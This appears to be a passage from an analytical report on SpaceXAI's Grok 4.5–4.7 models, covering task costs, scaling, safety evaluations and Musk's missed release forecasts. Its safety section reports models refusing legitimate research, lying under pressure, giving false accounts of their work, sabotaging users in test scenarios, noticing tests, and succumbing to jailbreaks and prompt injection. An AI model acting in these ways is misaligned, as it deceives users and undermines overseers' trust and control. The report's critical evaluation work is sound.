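| Grok 4.5 (high) | 4.1 | $0.31 |
| Grok 4.6 (high) | 4.1.1 | $0.84 |
| Grok 4.6 (high) | 4.3.2 | $1.86 |
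| Grok 4.7 (high) | 4.3.2 | about $2.73 |
| Grok 4.7 (xhigh) | 4.3.2 | $3.74 |
| Grok 4.6 (xhigh) | 5.0.2 | $4.68 |

The $0.31 and $0.84 figures are almost directly comparable, since versions 4.1 and 4.1.1 differ little. Part of the 53-cent increase may come from the price of cached input, which Artificial Analysis listed for Grok 4.5 as $0.50 per million tokens in July but $0.30 in August.

The firm's page on Grok 4.5 supports the lower figure, at least for the later months. It lists an average price of $1.21 per million tokens for a mix of 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. If *c* is the cached price, then

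0.7*c* + 0.2 × $2 + 0.1 × $6 = $1.21,

so *c* is $0.30. The equivalent average for Grok 4.6, $1.35, gives $0.50.

If the July measurement used $0.50, the price did not change between the two measurements. If it used $0.30, the higher price explains at most 15 cents of the 53-cent increase. Output accounted for about 8 of Grok 4.5's 31 cents, and even if every input token had come from the cache, the higher price would have raised the other 23 cents only to 38. At least 38 cents of the increase must therefore have another cause.

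Grok 4.6 almost certainly used more tokens per task than Grok 4.5, because less effective caching is unlikely to explain most of the rise from $0.50 to $0.84 per task. New input costs four times as much as cached input, so the cached share has a large effect on the total. But if 95% of Grok 4.5's input was cached, that share would have had to fall to about 5% for Grok 4.6 to reach $0.84 with the same number of tokens. The September comparison by Artificial Analysis also fits higher token use, because it placed Grok 4.5, but not Grok 4.6, among the models with the best scores for the amount of output they produced.

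Digital Matters' figures for Grok 4.7 all use one version of the index. About 87 cents of the $1.88 difference between Grok 4.6 at high effort and Grok 4.7 at xhigh comes from changing the model. The other $1.01 comes from raising the effort, and none comes from prices.

At the same setting, Grok 4.7 costs 47% more, and its longer output probably explains less than two thirds of the increase. When Artificial Analysis ran Grok 4.6 at xhigh on version 5.0.2, the model used 4.55 billion input tokens and produced 79.9 million output tokens. Even if every input token had come from the cache, the input would have cost about $2,275. The output would have cost $479, or 17% of the total. For Grok 4.5 in July, output was about 27% of the cost.

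Output makes up 17% to 27% of Grok 4.6's cost, so doubling the output would raise the total cost by the same percentage. The remaining 20 to 30 percentage points of the increase would have to come from input, possibly because less of it was cached. The cached share is the least stable part of these figures because Artificial Analysis measures it live. A change in SpaceXAI's servers could therefore alter a model's published cost even if the model had not changed.

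No single version of the index has a cost for all three models. We can still make a rough estimate by multiplying the increases measured on different versions, as economists do when the goods in a price index change. At high effort, Grok 4.6 cost 2.7 times as much per task as Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.7 cost 1.47 times as much as Grok 4.6. A task therefore costs about four times as much with Grok 4.7 as with Grok 4.5.

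That removed much of Grok's price advantage. Grok 4.6 was on the index's price-performance frontier in August, but by September 4 no SpaceXAI model was. GPT-6 Astra at max effort cost $3.26 per task on version 4.3 of the index, less than Grok 4.7 at xhigh on version 4.3.2. The costs can be compared because only judging and ratings changed between those versions.

We can also match the models by cost, since Grok 4.7 uses more computing than Grok 4.6 at the same effort label. Raising the effort from high to xhigh makes Grok 4.7 37% more expensive. If the increase is the same for Grok 4.6, it costs about $2.55 at xhigh, close to the $2.73 for Grok 4.7 at high. On DeepSWE, Grok 4.6 scored 67.0% at xhigh and Grok 4.7 scored 71.0% at high. For a customer with a fixed budget, the improvement is therefore closer to four points than six.

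### How much to credit to size

Grok 4.6 improved on Grok 4.5 without being a larger model. At high effort, it gained about 11 points on DeepSWE, 217 on GDPval and 270 on AA-Briefcase. At the same effort, the gains from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7 were only about half as large on DeepSWE and AA-Briefcase, and less than a sixth as large on GDPval. Grok 4.7 improved more than Grok 4.6 had in circuit design and on Terminal-Bench.

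These gains also limit how much the 600 billion additional parameters could have contributed. The larger base model accounts for at most 34 points on GDPval, unless the new reinforcement learning made the model worse at office work. The limit for Terminal-Bench is too high to be useful, and much of the gain there probably came from the new training on long tasks.

Tests of factual knowledge would be better for detecting an effect of size, because a model acquires most of that knowledge in pretraining. Scores on such tests hardly changed between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, which probably share a base model. The score on GPQA Diamond rose from 93.1% to 93.5%, and the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from 42.7% to 44.1%. Under the version 4.3 index weights, with factual recall excluded, office tests account for 3.8 of the 4.7 points that Grok 4.6 gained.

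Grok 4.7 shows no clear jump in knowledge either. According to figures Cross reported, it answered 47% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly, compared with 46% for Grok 4.6. But Artificial Analysis may have used different versions of the test for the two models, and Grok 4.7 declined to answer more often, on about 38% of questions compared with 32%. A test that required an answer to every question would be more informative, because Grok 4.7, the larger model, could not lose points by declining questions it could have answered correctly.

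SpaceXAI would need to test the old and new base models, each with the old and new post-training, to separate the effect of size from that of post-training. Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 are two of these four combinations. Suppose Grok 4.6 scores 20 on a test, Grok 4.7 scores 38, the old base with the new training scores 30, and the new base with the old training scores 24. The new base then adds 4 points with the old training and 8 with the new. If SpaceXAI tested only one of the two missing combinations, it would see only one of these gains.

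Even all four would measure the effect of the new base model as a whole, including any changes to its data and pretraining length. To isolate the effect of size, the company would have to train two base models of different sizes on the same data. It could do this at a tenth of the scale, with 150 and 210 billion parameters, though the result might not hold for the full-sized models.

The length of the reinforcement learning matters too. Scores often rise slowly at first, then faster, and then level off. One way to describe such a curve is

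score = *S* + (*M* − *S*) / (1 + (*H*/*C*)ᵇ),

where *S* is the score at the start, *M* is the maximum that the model approaches, *C* is the computation spent so far, *H* is the computation needed to get halfway, and *b* sets how steep the curve is.

In an invented example, both models start at 10 and *b* is 1. The smaller model has a maximum of 40 and gets halfway there from 10 after one unit of computation. The larger has a maximum of 50 but needs two units to get halfway, partly because each attempt uses more computation. The smaller model leads 25.0 to 23.3 after one unit, but the larger leads 42.0 to 36.7 after eight. SpaceXAI would therefore have to compare the models at several points in training, with equal computation at each, to find out whether the larger one learns faster or only has a higher limit.

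## Safety tests and safeguards

SpaceXAI published long lists of safety results for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, but its launch post for Grok 4.7 gives only two figures. Grok 4.6 refused almost every openly dangerous request in the company's own tests but did much worse on an outside test with disguised requests. The published results leave out several risks that matter for a model that works alone for hours.

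### What SpaceXAI published, and when

SpaceXAI dated the Grok 4.5 model card July 14, six days after the launch. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) criticized the company for releasing the model with no safety documentation. *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) made the same complaint about Grok 4 a year earlier.

The Grok 4.6 card is dated August 12, the day the model launched. But the next day, Forkast complained in *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) that SpaceXAI had again released a model without a card. Either Forkast missed the card or SpaceXAI posted it later than its date suggests. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), also from launch day, classifies Grok 4.6 as a "fine-tuning of Grok 4.5", so the two almost certainly share a base model.

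On August 17 SpaceXAI revised the Grok 4.6 card and corrected four results. Three were from safety tests, namely HackerBench (requests for help with hacking), MASK (honesty) and the self-harm test, and the fourth was from the Legal Agent Benchmark. The changelog does not give the old figures, so readers cannot tell how large the errors were or whether they made the model look safer or less safe.

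SpaceXAI's launch post for Grok 4.7 has two paragraphs on safety. It doesn't link to a model card, and it is unclear whether one exists. The company says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes "detailed model cards for each of our frontier models". Grok 4.7 is surely a frontier model, since SpaceXAI describes it as the company's most capable model for coding and office work.

### Dangerous abilities

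SpaceXAI tests dangerous abilities with the safeguards off to find out what someone could do with the model if the safeguards failed. High scores on these tests are a reason for stronger safeguards. The company ran all the tests in this table itself.

| Test | What it measures | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing known software vulnerabilities | 79.0% | 79.7% |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known flaws in web applications | 35.2% | 39.8% |
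| SecureCodeReview | Fixing security flaws without adding new ones | 49.4% | 58.7% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | 83.2% | 90.1% |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| WMDP-Chem | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving problems in virology lab work | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| LAB-Bench practical | Everyday laboratory skills | 71.1% | 80.7% |
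| ProtocolQA | Finding the worst mistake in a lab protocol | 87.0% | 79.6% |

SpaceXAI says Grok 4.6's cybersecurity gains are mostly in defense. The scores largely support this, rising nine points for fixing flaws and less than one for reproducing them. The exception is CVE-Bench, where the score rose almost five points. The distinction is only partly reassuring, because attackers and defenders both have to find the flaw first.

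xAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 and says they confirmed its findings on the model's cyber abilities. It does not name the evaluators or publish their results.

Comparisons with rivals on these tests need care. In SpaceXAI's first card for Grok 4.5, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 0.0% on CyberGym because it refused every task. CyberGym tests ability, but this score reflected Opus 4.8's safeguards. Six days later SpaceXAI replaced it with 78.1%, from tests Anthropic ran without safeguards, which cut Grok 4.5's lead from 80 points to two.

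The same revision changed the description of the WMDP tests from being run with Grok's safeguards on to being run with them off, but the scores stayed at 90.9% and 87.3%. One description was probably wrong, unless the safeguards made no difference to the scores.

In biology and chemistry, Grok 4.6 did better than Grok 4.5 on some tests and worse on others, which is unsurprising because the two models share a base. Both know a great deal about these subjects. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Grok 4.6 scored about three times the human score of 22% listed in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April. xAI cautioned that such baselines probably underestimate specialists working on questions from their own area.

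SpaceXAI concludes that Grok 4.6 offers "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". That conclusion does not cover how much the model could help someone without training, who has more to gain from an assistant that can find mistakes in a procedure.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

The next table shows how often each model failed tests of its behavior. For the three weapons tests, the failure rate is 100% minus SpaceXAI's published refusal rate, so lower is better in every row.

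| Test | What counts as a failure | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerBench v0.2 | Helping with harmful or dual-use cyber requests | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| General refusals | Helping with harmful requests, in six languages | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Autointent-Bio | Helping with dangerous biology requests | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Autointent-Chem | Helping with dangerous chemistry requests | 3.3% | 0.0% |
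| FORTRESS-RN | Helping with radiological or nuclear requests | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Child safety | Helping with child abuse requests | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Standard jailbreaks | Giving in to a known trick | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT | Giving in to a trick from a published set | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Long-horizon jailbreaks | Giving in over a longer exchange | – | 1.0% |
| Self-harm | Assisting, or failing to direct the user to help | 0.50% | 0.84% |
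| MASK-Rectified | Lying under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Sycophancy | Dropping a right answer to agree with the user | 0.01% | 0.04% |

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran FORTRESS-RN, and SpaceXAI ran the other safety tests itself. Outside organizations ran most of the card's tests of coding and office work, so the evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on ability.

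The improvement on dangerous biology and chemistry requests is welcome, but a model that refused every question about either subject would also score 0.0%. Both test sets include harmless questions, and SpaceXAI does not report how many of those Grok 4.6 refused. SpaceXAI does report refusals of legitimate tasks on HackerBench, where Grok 4.6 refused none.

HackerBench includes dual-use requests, which could help someone carry out an attack or prevent one. Opus 4.8 helped with 22.8% of the requests that SpaceXAI thinks a model should refuse, GPT-5.5 with 25.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.7%. These numbers do not show that rivals have weaker safeguards, because SpaceXAI chose which requests count as unacceptable. A competitor that deliberately allows more security research would fail on requests that its own policy permits.

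The change from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 on HackerBench is small. SpaceXAI does not give the number of prompts, but if there were 116, for example, failure rates of 7.8% and 6.9% would mean nine and eight failures.

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or staging a request so that a model does something it would normally refuse. Far fewer of SpaceXAI's standard jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.6 than on Grok 4.5, but more than twice as many jailbreaks from StrongREJECT did. SpaceXAI does not comment on the increase.

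A likely reason for the difference is that SpaceXAI keeps adding attacks to its own set and patches the failures it finds. A later model should then do well against attacks the company knows about, but may not resist others. The standard result for Grok 4.5 is also unchanged from the 0.73% that SpaceXAI published in July. If the company has added attacks since then without retesting Grok 4.5, the two models' figures come from different sets of attacks.

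An average failure rate is a poor measure of how well a model resists a determined attacker. A rate of 0.04% might mean that every attack works once in 2,500 attempts, or that one attack in 2,500 works every time. In the second case, anyone who learns of that attack can use it until SpaceXAI blocks it.

Grok 4.6 fails the self-harm test if it assists, refuses without directing the user to help, or doesn't recognize an implied crisis. Its failure rate is higher than Grok 4.5's. SpaceXAI described the criteria in less detail in July, so stricter grading could account for part of the increase.

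### Honesty

MASK tests whether a model lies under pressure. The tester puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, then asks about the same fact neutrally in a separate conversation. If the neutral answers are consistent and the first answer contradicts them, the model lied. This separates lying from being wrong, because a model that believes something false gives the same answer both times.

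In April xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 27% for Grok 4.20, down from 43% for Grok 4. The rate for Grok 4.5 was 0.67%, but SpaceXAI had changed the grading. The new test, MASK-Rectified, no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That change is sensible, but it may account for much of the drop. Under the new grading, Grok 4.6's dishonesty rate was nearly three times that of Grok 4.5.

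SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 card leaves out two other tests that were in the Grok 4.5 card. The first measured political and similar bias by asking the same contentious question with opposite framings, and Grok 4.5 gave slanted answers 20.4% of the time. This was the worst result in the Grok 4.5 card's section on behavior.

The second, FalseClaimBench, compared an agent's account of its work with the files it left behind. Grok 4.5's claims were fully true 84% of the time, and Opus 4.8's 59%. A new result would have been particularly useful for Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7, which SpaceXAI built for longer tasks, because someone who leaves an agent working for hours relies on its final report.

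### The framework and its missing thresholds

Developers publish safety frameworks to say in advance which risks they will test for and what results would stop a release. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on June 30, eight days before Grok 4.5 came out. It covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model; and harmful manipulation.

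The previous version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), set two numerical limits for release. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to lie less than half the time on MASK. The June version has no numbers. xAI instead promises to compare each risk with "risk tiers" and a safety margin, but does not say what the tiers or the margin are.

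In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI says that the model's dual-use knowledge is below the framework's safety thresholds. Outsiders cannot check this because the current framework states no such threshold, and the limits in the old one covered refusals and honesty, not knowledge.

xAI did not need to drop the old limits to release these models. Grok 4.5 helped with 2.1% of dangerous biology requests and 3.3% of dangerous chemistry requests, both under one in 20, though the old limit may have referred to a different set of questions. Both models were also far below the honesty limit, even allowing for the change in grading.

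The new framework is stricter in other ways. xAI commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year and requires evaluation before public release. Its security plans now cover state-sponsored attackers, whereas the old ones aimed to keep the model safe from "a motivated non-state actor".

xAI also changed its view of the cyber risk. In December it wrote that its models were still below a human professional at offensive hacking, and it relied mainly on training them to refuse. By June it considered leading models capable enough to give attackers "meaningful uplift". It now uses filters and monitoring as well.

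#### Is loss of control still assessed?

The Grok 4.20 card had a section on loss of control with four kinds of test. xAI measured lying, sycophancy and overconfidence, and used an automated tool to put the model in elaborate scenarios and look for sabotage. It also gave an early version to outside evaluators, who checked for deception and scheming.

Grok 4.20 acted against its user in 14% of the relevant sabotage scenarios and against xAI in 4%, down from 23% and 12% for Grok 4. The scenarios were extreme. In one, the user was deliberately flooding a village. A model that overrides its user when it is sure of being right will also do so when it is wrong, though some people would prefer a model that intervened in cases like these.

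During these audits, Grok 4.20 mentioned in 9% of cases that it might be in a test, and xAI pointed out that the model could also notice a test without saying so. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, a problem xAI described in its 2025 framework.

The cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 have no section on loss of control. They still include tests of lying and sycophancy, under the heading "Behaviors", but no sabotage audit, measure of test awareness or test of manipulation. SpaceXAI may have run such tests privately. Under the June framework it has to document its assessments but does not promise to publish them.

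Two tests of agent misuse are also gone. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out openly malicious tasks, and Grok 4.20 did so 30% of the time. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Those attacks succeeded 33% of the time against Grok 4.20.

Both results were poor, and the risks have grown since April because Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 work in code repositories and office software, where they constantly read text that other people wrote. SpaceXAI has not published evidence on whether the newer models resist prompt injection better. Forkast's broader complaint that SpaceXAI does not document what Grok does autonomously is largely fair, though Forkast may have been wrong about the missing card.

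### A test with disguised hazards

The most informative outside result comes from LatchBio, which tests AI models on biological work. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) describes LatchBio's findings on Grok 4.6. One LatchBio test mixes routine research tasks with 46 that look routine too but hide something dangerous, for instance in the attached data or behind a misleading file name. A model that only reacts to alarming words will block harmless work and miss the hidden hazards.

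Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the dangerous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. It was the only model to score above 50% on both. LatchBio combines the two rates in a harmonic mean:

score = 2 × R × C / (R + C),

where *R* is the share of dangerous tasks refused and *C* the share of routine tasks completed. With Grok 4.6's figures this gives 61.9%, close to the average of 62.1% that SpaceXAI reports across several harnesses. The formula punishes one-sided models. A model that refused 90% of the dangerous tasks but completed only 30% of the routine ones would score 45%, and one that refused everything would score zero.

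Grok 4.6 did better than the other models tested, but it still failed to refuse about four in ten dangerous tasks. It had refused every dangerous biology request in SpaceXAI's own tests, probably because the purpose of those requests was easier to see. A limit such as "fewer than one in 20" therefore means little unless we also know how well the test disguises its questions.

### Grok 4.7's new safeguards

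SpaceXAI says that it built Grok 4.7 with "an entirely new safeguard stack" and that no model it has tested is better at refusing or at resisting jailbreaks. The company does not describe the new system or publish the jailbreak results.

We know more about the safeguards for Grok 4.6 than for Grok 4.7. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.6 to refuse certain requests, added instructions to its system prompt (the standing text a model receives before the user's message), and on some products screened requests with filters before they reached the model. It also monitors accounts for patterns of abuse.

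If a filter misses 10% of dangerous requests and the model alone would comply with 5%, then 0.5% get through, provided the two fail independently. In practice the rate is likely to be higher, because a well-disguised request may get past both. The safeguards' mistakes on harmless requests add up, so a filter and a model that each wrongly stop 1% of them will together stop about 2%.

Grok 4.7 let through 3.3% of risky dual-use prompts on HackerBench v0.3. Grok 4.6 let through 6.9%, but that was on version 0.2, and SpaceXAI has not explained what changed between the versions. The company also says that Grok 4.7 "rarely" blocks legitimate security work, without giving a rate. Grok 4.6 never blocked such work on version 0.2.

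Grok 4.7's 62.4% on LatchBio's biosafety benchmark may not show progress. SpaceXAI does not name the test, but the figure is very close to Grok 4.6's 62.1%. If both come from the same test, the new safeguards raised the score by 0.3 points. Even that gain is doubtful, because 62.1% is an average across harnesses, and Grok 4.6's best single result must have been at least that high. A combined score also cannot show whether Grok 4.7 refuses more dangerous tasks but completes fewer routine ones, or the reverse.

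### How much should a model refuse?

SpaceXAI presents Grok as a model that doesn't interfere with legitimate work. It promised in the Grok 4.5 card not to restrict any legitimate use, and said that it would "never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". The Grok 4.6 card repeats the second promise but replaces the first with the goal of preserving legitimate uses, including scientific research, AI research and work on protecting critical infrastructure.

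The promise about fallbacks matters because a programmer who doesn't know that a weaker model has taken over may trust code that needs more checking, and a scientist comparing models may draw the wrong conclusion. SpaceXAI labels the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 "with fallback", which suggests that another model handles some of its requests, though the label doesn't show whether users are told. Telling users about the switch would avoid the deception, and an answer from a weaker model might serve them better than a refusal.

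Overcautious models also cause problems. On SpaceXAI's internal test of AI research tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused two of 29 and GPT-5.5 refused one. SpaceXAI argues that needless refusals in biology hold back doctors, researchers and the people who watch for outbreaks. It considers this risk "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use".

Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of the most sensitive biology questions on BioUseBench, another internal test, up from 83.3% for Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI describes these questions as non-malicious, though the answers could help someone cause harm. The company therefore accepts that its model will turn away honest researchers on these topics.

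Critics doubt that SpaceXAI takes the worst risks seriously enough. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that the framework did very little to reduce risk and that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model can tell the truth in short conversations and still pursue a harmful goal over a long task. The objection is stronger for the Grok 4.6 card, where nearly the only remaining tests for loss of control are MASK and sycophancy.

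According to a later addition to the post, shortly after publishing the framework xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above the company's own maximum of 50%. xAI argued that this was no serious concern because people would use the model for coding rather than as a general assistant. That argument would be hard to make now, because SpaceXAI's main products are coding and office agents that act on their own.

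The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, came out in July, too early to cover Grok 4.6 or Grok 4.7. The best outside evidence on how Grok 4.6 handles dangerous requests is therefore still LatchBio's test, which covers only biology.

The disagreement over refusals depends largely on how rare malicious users are and how much harm they could do. If one biology request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter stops 90% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones, it blocks about 111 legitimate requests for every malicious one it stops. That is probably too many for questions about a minor software flaw, but few for requests for help with a pathogen that could start a pandemic. SpaceXAI's equal weighting of the two risks is therefore hard to defend in that part of biology.

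Vetting users can reduce the conflict, because researchers the company has checked do not have to pass the same filter as everyone else. SpaceXAI has begun to do this in cybersecurity, inviting selected partners to use Grok 4.7's offensive abilities for defense research. It has not announced a similar program for biology.

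## Promised and actual release dates

In 2026, Musk's forecasts for Grok releases were usually too early. Grok 4.6 came out five days after his first target, and Grok 5 is more than eight months behind the date he gave in late 2025. The table lists his forecasts for specific models, with calendar dates in brackets for targets such as "a few weeks".

| Forecast made | Model | Target | Released | Days late |
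|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 14, 2025 | Grok 5 | First quarter of 2026 | Not by December 6 | At least 250 |
| April | Grok 4.4 | Early May (May 1–10) | Apparently never | – |
| April | Grok 4.5 | Three weeks after Grok 4.4 (May 22–31) | July 8 | 38–47 |
| May 25 | Grok 4.5 | Two to three weeks (June 8–15) | July 8 | 23–30 |
| By July 8 | Grok 4.5 | July 9 | July 8 | 1 day early |
| July 28 | Grok 4.6 | Around August 7 | August 12 | 5 |
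| July 28 | Grok 4.7 | A few weeks after Grok 4.6 (August 21–September 4) | September 21 | 17–31 |
| August 4 | Grok 4.6 | Probably next week (August 10–16) | August 12 | 0 |
| August 4 | Grok 4.7 | Three or four weeks (August 25–September 1) | September 21 | 20–27 |
| August 4 | Grok 5 | Before the end of 2026 | Not by December 6 | Not yet due |
| About August 13 | Grok 4.7 | Three to four weeks (September 3–10) | September 21 | 11–18 |
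| September 2 | Grok 4.7 | Ten days (September 12) | September 21 | 9 |
| September 12 | Grok 4.7 | A few more days (September 15–17) | September 21 | 4–6 |
| November 10 | Grok 5 | Perhaps two or three months (January 10–February 10, 2027) | Not by December 6 | Not yet due |

When the target is a range of dates, the shortest delay is counted from the end of the range and the longest from its start. A release inside the range counts as on time. On May 25, for example, "two to three weeks" meant June 8 to June 15, so the July 8 release was 23 to 30 days late. The 23-day figure is the fairer measure of Musk's error, since a release on June 15 would have kept his word.

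In the table, "a few weeks" means two to four weeks from August 7. If we allow six weeks, Grok 4.7 was only three days late. If we instead count two to four weeks from Grok 4.6's actual release, Grok 4.7 was 12 to 26 days late.

Time zones can also shift a date by a day. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the release on the evening of September 21 in the United States, when it was already September 22 in Europe. The table uses US dates for releases.

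### The April roadmap and the missing Grok 4.4

In April Musk outlined a series of increasingly large models, planned in quick succession. According to ITPUB's *Musk Claims Grok 5 Is AGI as xAI Unveils Two Trillion‑Parameter Models*, xAI had launched a beta of Grok 4.3, with 0.5 trillion parameters, on April 17. Grok 4.4, with 1 trillion, was planned for early May, and Grok 4.5, with 1.5 trillion, for three weeks later. The roadmap also included Grok 5, with 6 trillion.

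xAI apparently never released Grok 4.4. In late June the model answering most requests on X still had 0.5 trillion parameters, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), and xAI was already testing Grok 4.5 inside Musk's companies. Artificial Analysis also used Grok 4.3, not Grok 4.4, as the earlier model when it measured Grok 4.5's progress in July.

The most likely reason is that the larger model made Grok 4.4 redundant. V9, the base model for Grok 4.5, finished pretraining by May 25, only two to three weeks after Grok 4.4 was due. If Grok 4.4 had been a month late, xAI would have launched a model it was about to replace.

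Grok 4.5 also missed its April release date. On May 25 it was still in supervised fine-tuning, according to BASENOR's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026). Musk predicted that the remaining work would take at most three weeks, but it took more than six. His last forecast, reported in PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026), was that public access would begin on July 9, and the model came out a day earlier, on July 8.

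### Why Grok 4.7 slipped

Musk abandoned the August 7 release date for Grok 4.6 on August 4, when he said on SpaceX's results call that the model would come out "probably next week" (SpaceX, 2026). It came out the following week.

On the same call, he said Grok 4.7 was three or four weeks away. About nine days later, Axios reported that it was still three to four weeks away, so the target had slipped by about nine days. On September 2, he gave a firmer forecast of ten days, which The Standard calculated as September 12.

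On September 12, Musk postponed the release of Grok 4.7. 鞭牛士's *马斯克宣布Gork 4.7延迟发布* (2026) reported his explanation that the penalty for long responses in reinforcement learning might have been too strong, so the model gave up too early on hard problems. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) added that the model failed to check its work carefully.

A length penalty lowers an attempt's score for every token the model uses. It is meant to stop the model from rambling, but it can also teach the model to give up on hard problems. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the penalty is 0.01 per thousand tokens. If a hard problem takes 40,000 tokens and the model has a 30% chance of solving it, trying scores 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 on average. Giving up after 5,000 tokens scores −0.05, so training favors giving up. With half the penalty, trying is better, since it scores +0.10 on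 average and giving up scores −0.025.

The same applies to checking. Suppose a check uses 8,000 more tokens and raises the chance of success from 80% to 86%, a gain of 0.06 points. It is worth doing under the weaker penalty, which subtracts 0.04 points, but not under the stronger one, which subtracts 0.08.

SpaceXAI did not say how it fixed the problem. If it weakened the penalty and trained the model further, that would help explain Grok 4.7's high token use. Getting the model to keep working on hard tasks may have required giving up the token efficiency Musk had promised. SpaceXAI could have met the September 12 date, but probably with a worse model.

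### Did later forecasts do better?

Musk's forecasts missed by fewer days when he made them after pretraining. He was at least 38 days too early about Grok 4.5 before V9 was finished, and at least 23 days too early afterwards. His July forecasts missed by five days for Grok 4.6, whose base model almost certainly existed already, and by at least 17 days for Grok 4.7, which should have just finished pretraining. The November 2025 forecast for Grok 5 has missed by far more than any of these.

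The forecasts improved partly because they covered shorter periods, which usually leave less room for error. Dividing the actual wait by the longest wait Musk forecast gives a fairer comparison. The April row assumes that he published the roadmap around April 17.

| Forecast | Longest wait forecast (days) | Actual wait (days) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 5, November 14, 2025 | 137 | At least 387 | At least 2.8 |
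| Grok 4.5, April | 44 | 82 | 1.9 |
| Grok 4.5, May 25 | 21 | 44 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.6, July 28 | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7, July 28 | 38 | 55 | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.7, August 4 | 28 | 48 | 1.7 |
| Grok 4.7, about August 13 | 28 | 39 | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.7, September 2 | 10 | 19 | 1.9 |

The wait for Grok 4.5 was about twice as long as forecast both times, so by this measure a finished base model made little difference. Musk's forecasts for Grok 4.7 also did not become proportionally more accurate as the release approached. He seems to have underestimated the time needed for post-training in particular, which makes sense if its problems only show up once the model attempts hard tasks.

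Counting one forecast per model at each stage, there are only five to compare. Two were made before the end of pretraining (Grok 4.5 and Grok 5) and three after it (Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7). The two early forecasts missed by the most days, but that would happen one time in ten even if the stage of training made no difference and every ranking were equally likely. The later forecasts for Grok 4.7 add little evidence because they all concern one release, and a single problem in training can make all of them wrong.

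### Grok 5, from early 2026 to early 2027

Grok 5 had already been delayed before 2026 began. Winsome Marketing's *Elon Musk Delays Grok 5 to 2026, Claims It Might Achieve AGI* treated the early 2026 date as a postponement. Musk gave that date at an investment conference in November 2025, where he said the model would have 6 trillion parameters and was already in training, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. He said this was double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which would make Grok 4.7 smaller than Grok 4.

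Anna (2026) writes in *What Is Grok 5?* that xAI confirmed in January that the model was in training. xAI did not release it in the first quarter. The previous November, Musk had given it a 10% chance of reaching AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work), and by April he was writing that "Grok 5 is AGI".

On the August 4 call, Musk said that Grok 5 should be out before the end of the year, trained on all the data SpaceX had ever produced. That put the expected release at most 149 days away, compared with at most 137 days nearly nine months earlier, in November 2025.

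The November 10 forecast brought Grok 5's release closer, to between 61 and 92 days away. It also moved the release into 2027, so Musk no longer seems to expect to meet the target set in August, although that date has not yet passed. If Grok 5 slips in the same proportion as Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 did relative to the forecasts made after pretraining, it will come out between mid-March and late May 2027. This estimate is rough, and could be too optimistic if pretraining is still going on.

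The size of Grok 5 is uncertain. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that in April Musk listed seven models in training at Colossus II, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5.

Size alone could account for a long delay. If the active parameters and the training data both grew in proportion to total size, a 6-trillion-parameter model would need 16 times as much computation as a 1.5-trillion-parameter one, and a 10-trillion-parameter model about 44 times as much.

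Grok 5 also shares Colossus II with Anthropic, whose agreements with SpaceX cover about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to 新智元. When an analyst asked on the August call how SpaceX would divide its capacity in 2027, Musk guessed that Grok's training would take about 10%. That could slow Grok 5 down, but SpaceX expected to have over 2 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2026, and a tenth of that would still be half of its total in mid-2025.

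### Since Grok 4.7

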